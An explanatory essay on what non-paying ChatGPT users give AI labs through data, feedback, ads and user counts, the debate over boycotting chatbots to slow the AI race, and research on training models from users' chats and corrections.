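# What users give AI labs besides money: data, feedback and user numbers

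## What a user gives an AI lab besides money

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. The public can use some of their models for free. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had about 1.2 billion weekly active users in December 2026. A weekly active user is a person or account that the company counts as having used the product at least once in a week. ChatGPT has more than 100 million paying subscribers, so roughly eleven in twelve weekly users do not pay. The fraction is approximate because the subscriber total includes seats bought by businesses, and OpenAI has not published the split.

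People who pay nothing can still give a lab text to train on, feedback on its replies, an audience for advertisements, and a larger user count to show investors. Some people argue that this helps frontier labs in their race to build more capable models sooner, and that anyone who fears where the race leads should avoid the free products as well as the paid ones. Others reply that free users cost the labs money, that one user changes nothing, or that switching off training on one's chats removes the problem. Much of this disagreement is about facts, including what happens in an ordinary chat.

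### One free chat

Suppose a woman has a free ChatGPT account, has never changed its settings and has not opened the app for ten days. She asks for ideas for five packed lunches for her daughter, who is seven, is allergic to nuts and has no microwave at school. ChatGPT writes a plan for the week. It looks good, so she presses the thumbs-up button.

Then she rereads Thursday's lunch and finds almond butter. She types that almonds are nuts and asks for something else. The second reply replaces the almond butter with hummus. She ignores the advertisement below it for a grocery delivery service, copies the plan into her notes and closes the app. The exchange has taken four minutes, and she has paid nothing.

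### What OpenAI gets from it

Conversation data includes a user's prompts, the model's replies and any files the user attaches. OpenAI says in *How your data is used to improve model performance* that ChatGPT improves through further training on people's conversations, unless they opt out of this. It adds that the content people share helps to improve its models' "general capabilities and safety". OpenAI gives no figures, though, and it has some reason to overstate the benefit if it wants people to keep sharing.

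Even when a lab doesn't train on conversations, its staff can learn from them what people want and where the model fails. Tom's Guide's *Ever wonder why ChatGPT is free?* compares free users to a focus group, arguing that no internal testing team could match the variety of questions that hundreds of millions of people ask. The lunch chat is a small example, since a tester might well check that the model identifies almonds as nuts but never think to check whether it still treats them as nuts four lunches into a plan.

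Users give explicit feedback when they deliberately judge a reply, such as by pressing the thumbs-up button or choosing between two answers shown side by side. A rating can also give the company the surrounding chat. OpenAI may train on the entire conversation attached to a rating, even when the user has opted out of training. Anthropic also stores the entire related conversation when someone rates a reply from its model, Claude.

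In this case the explicit feedback is wrong, because the woman approved a plan that would have put an allergen in her daughter's lunchbox. Her next message is better evidence. She meant it as a request, not a rating, but a person or a program can work out from it that the first reply failed and exactly where. Judgements inferred from behaviour in this way are called implicit feedback. Common sources include rephrasing a request, accepting a code suggestion and leaving in the middle of a task. Implicit feedback is plentiful, since even users who never rate a reply produce it, but it is ambiguous, because someone who leaves after one reply may be satisfied or may have given up.

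OpenAI sells her attention to the grocery service. When the company announced its first advertising tests, the news site iAfrica reported that ads would appear on the free tier and the $8-a-month Go plan, at the bottom of the conversation and matched to its topic. Advertisers can now bid per click, and according to OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads*, the system does not share conversations or personal details with them. Under per-click pricing, the ad she ignored earned nothing that evening, but it may still have given OpenAI useful information. In a March 2026 update to *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, the company reported low dismissal rates and said that ads were becoming more relevant as it learned from feedback. Such data improves the advertising rather than the model. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) puts advertising revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year by the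 end of August.

The last channel is user numbers. Because the woman had not opened ChatGPT for ten days, Tuesday's chat adds one to the week's active users. If she comes back on Wednesday, she adds more conversation data and sees more ads, but the weekly count does not change. Companies publish these counts when they matter. OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users in February 2026 while announcing a $110 billion funding round, according to the trade publication Search Engine Land. The counts are not always comparable. When OpenAI announced one billion active users that July, the total included users of its coding tool Codex and its ChatGPT Work platform as well as ChatGPT, according to CTV News. OpenAI did not specify whether the count was weekly or monthly, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI reaches one billion active users as it cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026).

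Free users may later become subscribers, which Tom's Guide treats as the main reason free access exists. That is future revenue, so it belongs with the question of whether free users pay their way. But users who stay also supply more conversation data over time, even though each still counts as one user. TechSpot reports that, according to OpenAI, people send around 50% more messages a day six months after signing up.

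Users also cost OpenAI money, because each reply uses chips and electricity. Labs do not publish the exact cost, but prices give a rough idea. TechSpot reports that in July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, one of its cheaper models, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. A token is a word or a piece of one. If the lunch chat took in 2,000 tokens and produced 1,500, it would come to $0.0004 plus $0.0018 at those prices, or about a fifth of a cent. OpenAI's own cost will differ from its price, and free users may get a different model. If each of 1.1 billion non-paying users had one chat of that size a week, the total would be around $2.4 million a week, and many users have far more chats than that.

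### Where a chat could enter a model

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists the stages of building a model as preparing data, pre-training, post-training, and then evaluation and improvement after release. In pre-training, engineers give the model a very large amount of text and have it predict each next token. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. Repeating this over trillions of tokens produces a model that encodes a great deal of knowledge and can continue almost any text. The model does not yet reliably answer questions, and might continue a request for five packed lunches with a request for five dinners.

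Post-training turns this into an assistant. Typically the lab first trains the model on good replies that people have written, and then on people's preferences. For the second part, the model produces two replies to the same prompt and a person picks the better one. Nobody could judge every reply a model gives in training, so the lab uses a limited set of such choices to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which replies people prefer. The reward model gives each reply a score, r. In the standard version, the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

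P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the reward model gives two replies equal scores, the predicted probability that a person prefers either one is 50%. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring reply's probability to about 73%, and a lead of three points to about 95%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. The lab then has the main model write many new replies, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the main model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The lab usually adds a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point, because training for the score alone tends to produce high-scoring replies that read badly.

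User data could come in at several of these points. A lab could add the lunch prompt to those for which paid raters compare replies. It could use the corrected plan as an example for the model to imitate. The two plans also already form a comparison, in which the user prefers hummus to almond butter and explains why. The thumbs-up is harder to use because it marks one reply as good without ranking it against another, and here it would push the scores in the wrong direction.

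Labs do not strictly need user data. They hire people to write and compare replies, and they can use other models for some of the judging. They also train on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check, which doesn't require anyone's preferences. The value of chats to a lab is therefore their marginal value, meaning what one more user or conversation adds to everything the lab already has.

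### Why some people object to faster progress

Critics of the race believe that AI capability is growing faster than anyone's ability to control it. They say nobody yet knows how to make sure that a system more capable than its makers will do what they intend, and that discovering this by accident would do more harm with each more powerful generation. They also fear misuse, such as cyberattacks or the design of biological weapons, and some think that losing human control over AI could lead to human extinction. Competition increases these risks, they argue, because a lab that stops for another month of testing may lose customers and staff to one that does not. They most want time for safety research and for governments to write rules. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4,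 then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months.

Plenty of people reject this view. Some think the dangers are remote or overstated. Others accept the dangers but expect the medical and economic benefits of faster progress to outweigh them, or prefer that a careful lab lead. Readers who see no harm in faster progress have little reason to care whether a free chat contributes to it, so the argument about free use is mainly among people who are at least somewhat worried.

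### Helping a company, speeding up the race, and being to blame

Even among them, the discussion often goes wrong by treating three questions as one.

A user's contribution is the difference that their use makes to a lab's capability, money or standing, compared with not using it. This comparison depends on what the user would have done instead. If the woman had typed her question into Google's search engine, she would have given a query and some attention to the company that owns Google DeepMind, whereas opening a cookbook would have given nothing to any frontier lab. A user can also help a lab in one way and hurt it in another. For example, a user whose ratings are useful may still cost more to serve than the ads bring in.

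Users can help a lab without bringing more capable models any closer. According to ProPakistani (2026), OpenAI says its response speed, reliability, safety systems and consistency improve as usage grows. Those changes make the product better, but they don't by themselves make the next model more capable. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, has offered an argument linking usage to capability, which TechSpot quotes: "Broader adoption supports more investment. More investment improves intelligence and efficiency." If she is right, even a user whose chats never enter training helps speed up the race between labs. But she was writing to promote the company, and she doesn't say how much investment an additional free user attracts. Even a user who costs OpenAI money could speed up the race by adding to a user count that alarms a rival into releasing its next model early.

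Even if free use were proven to speed up the race, it would not follow that the woman did wrong by asking about lunches. She got something of value from the chat, her share of any effect may be tiny, and she may have had no reason to think there was one. On some moral views, these points excuse her. On others, a person can be to blame for knowingly taking part in a harmful practice even if their own part makes no measurable difference. Measurements of training data or investment can show how large the effect is, but they can't settle which view is right.

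## Three answers to whether free use helps a lab

Some people say that all use helps a lab, others that free use is harmless or even a burden to the lab, and others that it depends on whether the user withholds data. They also worry about different harms. Some fear that the race between labs will end in catastrophe, while others object to OpenAI's politics, the loss of privacy, or companies getting valuable data for free. Addressing one of these worries may not address another. Someone who moves from ChatGPT to Claude, for example, stops supporting OpenAI but still gives data and attention to a frontier lab.

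### Deleting even the free app

Dutch historian Rutger Bregman's essay in the Guardian, *Quit ChatGPT* (2026), also appeared in the Irish Examiner as *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism*. It mostly asks subscribers to cancel, but it also tells people on the free version to delete the app, "because your conversations still feed the machine." Bregman was writing in support of QuitGPT, a boycott campaign that has claimed four million participants, though that total draws on social media shares as well as signatures and app data, according to Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*.

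Bregman's complaint is political. He objects to a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a group that backs Donald Trump, and to US immigration officers' use of a screening tool powered by ChatGPT. He also objects to the deal that OpenAI signed with the Pentagon after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The closest he comes to AI safety is his charge that OpenAI helped to launch a $125 million lobbying effort against state AI laws. He says that he is not against AI and uses it in his work every day. For free users, his argument runs as follows:

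1. OpenAI and its leaders use their money and technology to support harmful politics.
2. The company is losing money and market share, so it would feel a boycott.
3. Free users help it too, because it can use their conversations.
4. Deleting the app takes seconds, and rival chatbots are at least as good.
5. Therefore free users should delete the app as well.

Only Bregman's claim about conversations is specific to free users, and he gives it a single sentence. He does not mention that users can stop OpenAI from training on their conversations. To show that OpenAI is vulnerable, he writes that it was on track to lose $14 billion in 2026 and that its market share had fallen from 69% to 45% in a year. He adds that investors watch its subscriber numbers closely, but deleting a free account does not change those numbers. If part of the $14 billion is spent on serving free users, deletion saves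 OpenAI a little money. His argument can hold only if free users' conversations, or their contribution to the overall user count, are worth more to OpenAI than the computing they use.

Bregman also tells readers to try another chatbot. That makes sense in a boycott of one company, but it offers little to someone who worries about the race as a whole. That person would also have to give up Claude and Google's Gemini.

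*Why not just boycott LLMs?* proposes something closer to this. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind a chatbot.) The author writes for people who already think that the race is dangerous and that more time for safety research would help, and wonders why they have hardly discussed a boycott. The post advises them to avoid ChatGPT and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, even when they are free. It says those who can't should use chatbots as little and adopt them as late as possible, just as someone who can't be vegan might still eat less meat. It also advises against giving the products free publicity, such as by posting AI-generated pictures to an account with 10,000 followers. The author concedes that a boycott by one small community might have little or no effect on the market.

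Some people who have cancelled ChatGPT subscriptions over AI risk go further and claim that a user's data may be worth more to OpenAI than the $20 monthly fee, though they don't estimate its value. If they are right, a subscriber who switches to the free plan and keeps chatting still gives OpenAI most of the value they did before.

The argument from AI risk has three main premises: faster progress leaves people less time to learn how to control AI; labs move faster when more people use their products, even for free; and most people could use chatbots less without losing much. If these are true, and it is wrong to help bring on a catastrophe when one could easily avoid doing so, people should give up free use or at least cut it down.

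An obvious reply is that one person's share of the effect is tiny. People who accept the argument can answer in two ways, each based on a different moral idea.

One answer is to multiply the chance of contributing to a disaster by the number of people it would kill. Even a very small chance can still matter if the disaster is large enough. Suppose, for illustration, that one person's chats raised the chance of human extinction by one in a trillion. With about eight billion people alive, that comes to 0.008 expected deaths, which is a lot compared with the benefit of help planning a week of packed lunches. But the same calculation applies to any tiny chance that the chats do good, such as by helping to bring forward a medical discovery. Anyone who reasons this way therefore needs to know whether the overall effect is good or bad, as well as how large it is.

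The other answer does not depend on effects. In *How should one feel morally about using chatbots*, a discussion on LessWrong, an online forum where people often debate AI risk, the person asking the question accepts that one user makes almost no difference. The post compares using a chatbot to eating at the best restaurant in town when it is run by someone who killed your family and got away with it. Your dinner would have no bad consequences, but you would still refuse to go. A LessWrong user called Alexei reasons similarly and doesn't use ChatGPT or anything like it. He compares his decision to veganism and does not try to convert his friends. Effects still matter to him somewhat, because he also says that individual choices are the only leverage a consumer has.

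Thomas Kwa, another participant, thinks the restaurant analogy fails because ChatGPT's makers were reckless, whereas the restaurant owner was malicious. Someone replied that most people would also avoid the restaurant of a person who had killed their family through recklessness. The analogy is also weak because the restaurant owner has already done the harm and the diner is judging it, while the harm that race critics fear is in the future. Many of them wouldn't object to a chatbot if they were convinced it wasn't bringing that harm closer.

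### Free use as harmless, or as a burden

Kwa thinks it is obvious that people can use chatbots with a clear conscience. He says that they raise his productivity by several percentage points and that more than a billion people use them, and he does not think a boycott is a feasible or especially good way to help the world. Other people who worry about AI risk argue that when one person quits, the company loses almost nothing and the person loses a useful tool.

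How much a person loses by quitting depends on who they are. A researcher who studies how to keep AI under control might do less of that research without a chatbot, in which case quitting would set back the cause it was meant to serve. The woman planning packed lunches would only have to spend a few more minutes with a cookbook. The comparison is therefore most persuasive for people who rely on AI for work that does a lot of good, and much less persuasive for casual free users.

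Some who make this comparison recommend donating instead of quitting. They say that giving less than a dollar a month to AI safety groups would cancel out a $20 subscription, though they give no calculation. Others doubt the principle, pointing out that someone could use the same reasoning to defend eating factory-farmed meat if they gave enough to animal charities.

Brendan Long gives the most carefully structured argument in *How should one feel morally about using chatbots*. It can be set out in four steps:

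1. Using an AI product is wrong if the use could itself cause a catastrophe, or if it increases the resources that go into making AI powerful enough to cause one.
2. Asking ChatGPT a question does not put humanity at risk.
3. The big AI companies can already raise as much money as they want, so one customer does not increase the resources they put into AI.
4. Therefore using ChatGPT, even the paid version, is not wrong on these grounds.

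Long says that if OpenAI needed another billion dollars, it would sell a billion dollars' worth of shares. If a company worth $500 billion did this, its existing owners would keep about 99.8% of it. If subscriptions had made the company worth $510 billion, the owners would keep a few thousandths of a percentage point more, but the company would have the same billion dollars to spend on chips. On this view, a customer's money makes the shareholders slightly richer but doesn't change the pace of research.

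Bregman and Long therefore disagree about a fact. Bregman describes a company so short of revenue that it has turned to advertising, while Long describes one that can get money whenever it asks. Both could be partly right, since a company can lose billions and still find investors. But investors' willingness to keep investing may depend on evidence that people want the product.

Long also says he might feel differently if his use led other people to use ChatGPT, if he belonged to a group large enough for a company to notice its boycott, or if he spent a significant amount. His argument is therefore narrower than a general defence of using chatbots, because it doesn't rule out an organised campaign.

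Long's argument also leaves out data. He discusses what a subscriber pays, and a free user pays less, so on money alone his argument applies even more strongly to free use. But a free user's chats may still give a lab more data to train on. Long could reply that a company with plenty of money can pay people to write and rate similar chats, but this works only if paid workers can produce what real users produce.

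Some participants in *What would stop you from paying for an LLM*, a 2024 online discussion, talked about free use and training data. One used several free services, including Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the replies of competing models, and was slightly worried about adding to the AI race, but not enough to stop. Another warned that many free services might train on people's chats but thought the effect on AI progress was minor compared with other things, though neither participant tried to measure it.

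Another argument is that free users are a net cost to a lab. If what they provide is worth less than the computing their chats use, someone who deletes the app in protest saves the lab money. Some of OpenAI's opponents therefore suggest using the free version as heavily as possible, to generate endless pointless stories, while giving the company no useful data.

People who boycott the free version have noticed that quitting both helps and hurts OpenAI. It saves the company computing power, but it also reduces the user numbers that give investors confidence. The boycotters cannot tell which effect is larger. The plan to waste OpenAI's money has the same problem, because a person who asks for a hundred pointless stories also counts as a weekly active user.

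One common reply is that OpenAI knows its own business and would not offer free access at a loss. This is reasonable for free access as a whole, but it does not show that OpenAI gains from each free user. A free plan can make money overall because, say, one person in ten later subscribes, even though the company loses money on the other nine. The reply also assumes that OpenAI has judged correctly, and companies sometimes spend heavily on growth that never becomes profitable.

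Participants in the 2024 discussion disagreed even about how much computing subscribers used. One suspected that the average subscriber used more than $20 worth a month, while another thought the average was well below $20. The first guessed that labs gained mainly through market share, publicity and new business customers, all of which free use might also bring. The discussion took place before OpenAI put advertisements in ChatGPT.

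### Using the chatbot but withholding the data

An opt-out is a setting or request that tells a company not to train on a user's conversations. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT* states that the company will not train on an individual's new conversations after they opt out, and that it does not use content from its business plans. This suggests a compromise in which people keep the tool and withhold what would help to build the next one:

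1. Conversation data is the main thing a free user provides that could make later models more capable.
2. By opting out, or by choosing an account whose terms exclude training, the user stops the lab from training on that data.
3. Whatever else the user provides, such as attention to advertisements and one more name in the weekly count, does little for capability.
4. Therefore a free user who withholds data contributes much less to the race than one who does not.

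The people who recommend opting out usually defend only parts of this argument, and mostly for reasons unconnected with the race. Privacy advocates cautiously support the claim that opting out keeps chats out of training. The Mozilla Foundation's *How to protect your privacy from ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* advises people to opt out when they can. The foundation is "pretty sure" that a company won't then train its chatbot on their prompts, but warns that it might still train on information about them from elsewhere. The foundation is concerned about what happens to personal information and makes no claim about AI progress.

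King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, examined why withholding data takes effort. They read the privacy policies that covered the chatbots of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2025, and compared them using categories drawn mainly from California's privacy law. All six companies appeared to train on chats by default, and some offered no way to opt out. The rules were also hard to find. OpenAI, for example, spread its own across at least six documents. Users who never look for the setting therefore usually let the company train on their chats without deciding to.

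King and her co-authors also explain why companies want the chats. Developers have already collected most of the English text on the public web, and more websites now block their crawlers, but customers supply new text. This gives some support to the idea that conversation data matters for capability, though the researchers caution that chats alone are not enough to build a frontier model. They mention the race only as a motive for gathering data. They worry about harm to the users, who may have disclosed health problems or may be children.

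#### Data as labour

Some economists and computer scientists have asked whether users should be paid. Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018), in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?*, argue that the usual approach neglects users' part in creating data and distributes the gains unequally. Two members of that team, Lanier and Weyl, explain the idea for a general audience in a commentary also called *Should we treat data as labor?* They say that technology companies treat data as capital that they may keep when they find it, like unclaimed land. If society treated it as labour instead, the people who produce it could expect payment and a say in the terms. Their examples of such work include tagging a friend in a photograph and reviewing a barber's shop.

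Lanier and Weyl blame the lack of payment for users' data partly on monopsony, a market with so few buyers that they can hold the price down. A user who refuses to provide data for free loses the service, with little effect on the company. They therefore propose data labour unions, which could bargain for many users together, call strikes and vouch for the quality of their members' data.

Critics of the AI race can use Lanier and Weyl's description of the problem, since it implies that companies profit from things people do not think of as work. But Lanier and Weyl want AI to be more productive, and they expect paid users to supply better data. If they are right, paying people for their chats, as they propose, could speed up the progress that race critics want to slow.

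#### Data leverage

*Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) focuses more on power than on wages. It defines data leverage as the influence people have over a company because its technology depends on data they produce, and it describes three ways to use that influence. In a data strike, people withhold or delete their data. In data poisoning, they supply harmful or misleading data to make the technology work worse, which may be illegal and can hurt other users. In conscious data contribution, they give their data to a competitor they would rather see succeed.

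People can join a data strike and still use the product. An Amazon customer, for example, can keep shopping but stop writing reviews. The paper predates ChatGPT, but a ChatGPT user who opts out of training and keeps chatting is doing much the same thing. That user still adds to the user count, so this kind of strike is weaker than quitting if user numbers matter more than data.

The size of the group matters because extra data usually brings diminishing returns. A model learns more from its first thousand examples than from a thousand added to a hundred million. A small strike therefore does little to a company with vast amounts of data, but the same few people can greatly help a small competitor that has hardly any. The paper also draws on earlier simulations of data strikes, which suggest that the strikers themselves would experience most of the decline in quality.

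Vincent and his co-authors want users to be able to demand changes such as better privacy, fairer sharing of profits and different content moderation. A strike gives users leverage only if the company knows what would end it, and the threat alone may be enough. Someone who quietly switches off training to avoid helping the race has made no demand, so they succeed only if the missing data slows the lab down.

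Moving data to a competitor raises a different problem for race critics, because it works by increasing competition, which they think makes labs hurry. Bregman's advice to leave ChatGPT and try an alternative is a form of conscious data contribution. Following his advice could weaken OpenAI without slowing the race, and could even speed it up.

Nicholas Vincent has since applied these ideas to frontier labs in *A Short Guide to Data Strikes and Conscious Data Contribution* (2026). He advises people to opt out by default, and to opt in only if they benefit directly or companies become much more open about how they use the data. He also suggests keeping copies of chats and switching between products, so that it is easy to leave one. He recommends opting out to preserve bargaining power, and thinks even AI enthusiasts have reason to do it. He does not endorse a campaign against any particular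 lab.

He thinks most people's data adds little. In a dataset of ten people, he says, one person's contribution might raise a model's accuracy from 80% to 90%. With ten million people, it might add 0.001 percentage points, a figure he made up to illustrate the scale. But he expects exceptions in subjects that only a handful of people understand well enough to produce good data or judge a model's answers.

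Within this line of research, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) do consider catastrophic risk in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*. They propose that trusted organisations should negotiate with AI companies on behalf of people who produce information, including users whose chats the companies store. Without such bargaining, they fear, very few people or companies could end up with most of the wealth and control over information. They also think that those who gained this power would have done so by setting safety aside. Bargaining could counter this by giving other groups some control over how companies use the information those groups produce.

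Even these authors do not propose withholding data to slow AI. They treat bargaining as a way to reduce danger if AI progress cannot practically be stopped or slowed, and they predict it would produce better models, because people provide better information when they share in the gains. Someone who wants a slower race can use their point that users have more power together than alone, but would have to bargain for different terms.

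### The premises on which they disagree

Much of the disagreement comes down to factual claims that people on one side take for granted and people on the other deny or leave out:

1. *Labs turn ordinary chats into more capable models.* Bregman's remark about feeding the machine suggests something like this, and so does the advice to withhold data for the sake of slowing the race. But labs might use chats mainly to improve existing products.
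2. *One more person's data makes a difference to a lab that already has a great deal.* Vincent expects the difference to be tiny for most people and larger for some experts.
3. *Opting out keeps back most of what matters.* This depends on what the company promises, what exceptions it makes, and how much it learns from users without training on their chats.
4. *Free users attract investment or push rivals to move faster.* Bregman thinks that investors' reactions make OpenAI vulnerable. Long thinks that the labs can raise money regardless of what one customer does.
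5. *A free user brings in more than they cost.* If not, quitting helps the company financially, though it may still lose data and standing.
6. *One person's decision affects what other people do.* Kwa and Long mostly consider a single user, while Bregman asks each person who quits to tell someone else why.
7. *People who quit stop supporting frontier labs.* Many would simply move to another lab's chatbot, which may be enough for a boycott of OpenAI but not for someone trying to slow the whole race.

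People who agree on all seven could still disagree about whether it is wrong to make a contribution too small to matter by itself. They could also disagree about whether doing good with a chatbot, or donating to AI safety, can make up for whatever help a user gives the lab.

They also want different things from AI companies. Lanier and Weyl would like AI to become more productive and its profits to reach more people. King and her co-authors want companies to ask before they train on someone's private conversations. If a lab paid its users, got their informed consent and built dangerous systems sooner as a result, only the critics of the race would have reason to object.

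## How chats, ratings and corrections are turned into training

Training a model directly on users' conversations, as Bregman's phrase about feeding the machine suggests labs do, can make the model worse. As a check on their own method, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, trained a small open model (one whose parameters anyone can download) to imitate the chatbot's side of thousands of real ChatGPT conversations. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test in which a judge model compares a model's replies with those of a reference model, fell from 37.9% to 18.9%. Some of the replies it copied came from older, weaker models, and users had shown some dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

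A chat log is useful mostly for the user's side, which shows what people ask for, which replies they like and what they object to. Engineers use each of these differently.

### Choosing the conversations

OpenAI was training on its customers' requests before ChatGPT existed. For InstructGPT, a 2022 model that became the pattern for later chatbots, the company took most of its prompts from those customers had typed into a trial page. Its researchers removed near-duplicates and used no more than 200 prompts from any one customer. Paid contractors then wrote good replies to some of the prompts and ranked the model's replies to others. Paid evaluators preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

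Chats can also contain users' judgements of the replies. Academic researchers often study these using WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their logs. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to sort the users' messages. About 27% opened a conversation and 40% made a new request. Another 27% retried the previous request with feedback, such as a clarification or complaint. About 5% repeated the request without adding anything, and just over 1% praised the reply. After the fifth turn, 83% of messages were retries with feedback, so people in long conversations are mostly trying to get a better reply.

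Many complaints are no use for training a model that serves everyone. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. The request is reasonable, but the next person who asks for pasta may want bacon. The researchers had a model keep only feedback that should apply to anyone asking the same question, and it kept 48%. The mother's objection to almond butter would pass this filter because she had mentioned the nut allergy at the start, but a complaint that her daughter was bored with hummus would not.

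### Fitting a reward model to ratings

To fit a reward model's scores, r, to people's actual choices, engineers minimise a loss, a number that is large when the preference formula gave a low probability to what the person chose:

loss = −log [1 / (1 + e^−(r_chosen − r_rejected))]

Suppose the reward model first gives the almond plan a score of 2 and the hummus plan a score of 1. It then assigns only a 27% probability to the mother's preference for the hummus plan, and the loss is 1.31. If training moves the scores to 0.5 for the almond plan and 2.5 for the hummus plan, the probability rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. These adjustments also change the scores of replies that nobody has rated. If thousands of people reject replies that ignore something they said earlier, other replies with the same fault will tend to score lower too.

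A choice between two answers fits this formula directly, but a thumbs-up on a single answer does not. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Meta handled this problem. Users of the company's chatbot, Meta AI, can press on a reply to add a heart, but only about one message in a thousand gets one. The team collected a million replies, chosen so that a tenth had hearts, and trained a small model to estimate the probability, p, that a reply would get a heart. The loss is −log p for a reply with a heart and −log(1 − p) for a reply without one. This method doesn't need pairs of answers, and it uses p as the score.

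The team tested these estimates on ten versions of its chat model. It scored each version's replies to the same 10,000 prompts, and the average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the number of hearts that each version received from real users. Meta could then predict before a release whether people would give a new model more hearts. To train a model to earn more hearts, the team had it write four replies to each prompt, kept the one with the best score and adjusted the model to make similar replies more likely. For other prompts, the team scored replies for helpfulness and safety, using reward models that it had trained on the judgements of paid annotators.

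### Reading the next message as a correction

A written complaint contains more information than a heart or a thumb because it usually says what was wrong.

Jin and colleagues turn each complaint into a pair of replies that a model can learn from:

1. A classifier finds a message in which the user objects to the last reply or asks again with more detail.
2. The model receives its old reply together with the objection, and writes a new version.
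3. A reward model scores both versions, and the engineers discard the pair if the new version scores lower.
4. Training makes the new version more likely as an answer to the original request, and the old version less likely.

In the lunch chat, the pair would be a plan with almond butter and the same plan without it. The model learns to write the better plan before anyone complains.

For the last step the researchers used direct preference optimisation, which needs no reward model because it works on the main model's own probabilities. If y⁺ is the new reply and y⁻ the old one, the loss is:

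loss = −log σ( β [ log(π(y⁺) / π_ref(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻) / π_ref(y⁻)) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model in training gives to a reply, π_ref is the probability from a frozen copy of the starting model, and σ(x) is 1 / (1 + e^−x), the same curve as in the preference formula. At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and σ gives 50%. If training doubles the probability of the new reply and halves that of the old one, the bracket comes to log 4, or about 1.39. With β at 0.1, σ then gives about 53%. β sets how far the model must move from its frozen copy for σ to reach a given percentage.

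Kleine Buening and his co-authors do without the rewritten reply. They run the same model over its old reply twice, once with only the conversation up to that point and once with the user's next message added. For each token in the reply they compare the two probabilities:

A = log [ π(token, given the conversation and the next message) / π(token, given the conversation) ]

Suppose the model gave "almond" a probability of 20% when it wrote the plan, and would give it 1% after reading that almonds are nuts. Then A is log(0.01/0.20), or about −3, and training makes "almond" less likely there. The word "Thursday" would be about equally likely either way, so its A is close to zero and training barely changes its probability. Nobody has to decide in advance which messages are complaints. When a user who had asked for an email then asked for 27 times 4, A was close to zero throughout the email.

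### What the corrections add

Any extra training may improve a small model, so a useful test of whether users' objections help is to compare training with them to the same training without them. Jin and colleagues ran this test on Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. In one version, the model rewrote its replies after reading the objections. In the other, it answered the same requests again without seeing the objections or its old replies.

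| Test | Before training | Trained on fresh replies | Trained on replies guided by objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against ChatGPT's original replies, with a model judging as the user might | 32.5% | 46.3% | 52.0% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length | 20.9% | 34.7% | 35.2% |
| Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests | 21.3 | 50.0 | 51.2 |

Most of the improvement came from the requests and from using a reward model to pick out good replies. The objections added almost six points when the judge considered what a particular user would like, but only about one point or less on the general tests.

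Data selection also made a large difference. When Jin and colleagues trained on guided rewrites without the quality filters, scores rose 2.5 points on the user-based test and 3.3 on the general ones. With the filters, they rose 23.4 and 17.7. Conversations from 1,268 people also produced a better model than the same amount of data from ten people.

The same team reports that feedback improved reasoning, raising average accuracy on four science and mathematics tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. But the users in this experiment were simulated. The researchers took 10,000 wrong solutions from an existing dataset in which people had marked each faulty step, and wrote messages pointing out where the mistake was. Few people who ask a chatbot for help with mathematics could find the mistake themselves. The team also did not test how much the model would have improved by redoing the problems without being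 told where it had gone wrong.

Kleine Buening and his co-authors trained models on 14,000 WildChat conversations from a subset that keeps about 3% of the collection and favours chats with signs of feedback. Qwen3-8B, another open model, improved on every main test they ran. Its AlpacaEval win rate rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score on hard mathematics and coding requests rose from 14.0 to 15.5. When it was trained on 14,000 randomly chosen conversations instead, its AlpacaEval win rate still rose, to 50.7%, but its mathematics and coding score fell to 13.4. A smaller model trained on the selected chats gained eight points on AlpacaEval and lost about one point on mathematics and coding. These results show that real chats can improve a model, but not whether they are better than other data, because the researchers mainly compared each model with itself before training.

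In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found that using complaints to write training replies helped one model on short questions but hurt it on longer, more complicated requests. They had GPT-4o-mini write new replies to requests that had drawn complaints, sometimes showing it the complaint and sometimes not, and trained two older open models on 20,000 conversations at a time. When they used conversations from WildChat, one of the models, Vicuna-7B, scored 6.86 out of 10 on 80 short questions after training on replies written with the complaints, and 6.38 after training on replies written without them. On the longer requests, it scored 26.0 before training, 23.4 after training on replies written with the complaints and 28.0 after training on replies written without them. The researchers suggest that a complaint often reveals something the user had not said at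 first. A model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may become worse at following instructions that were already clear.

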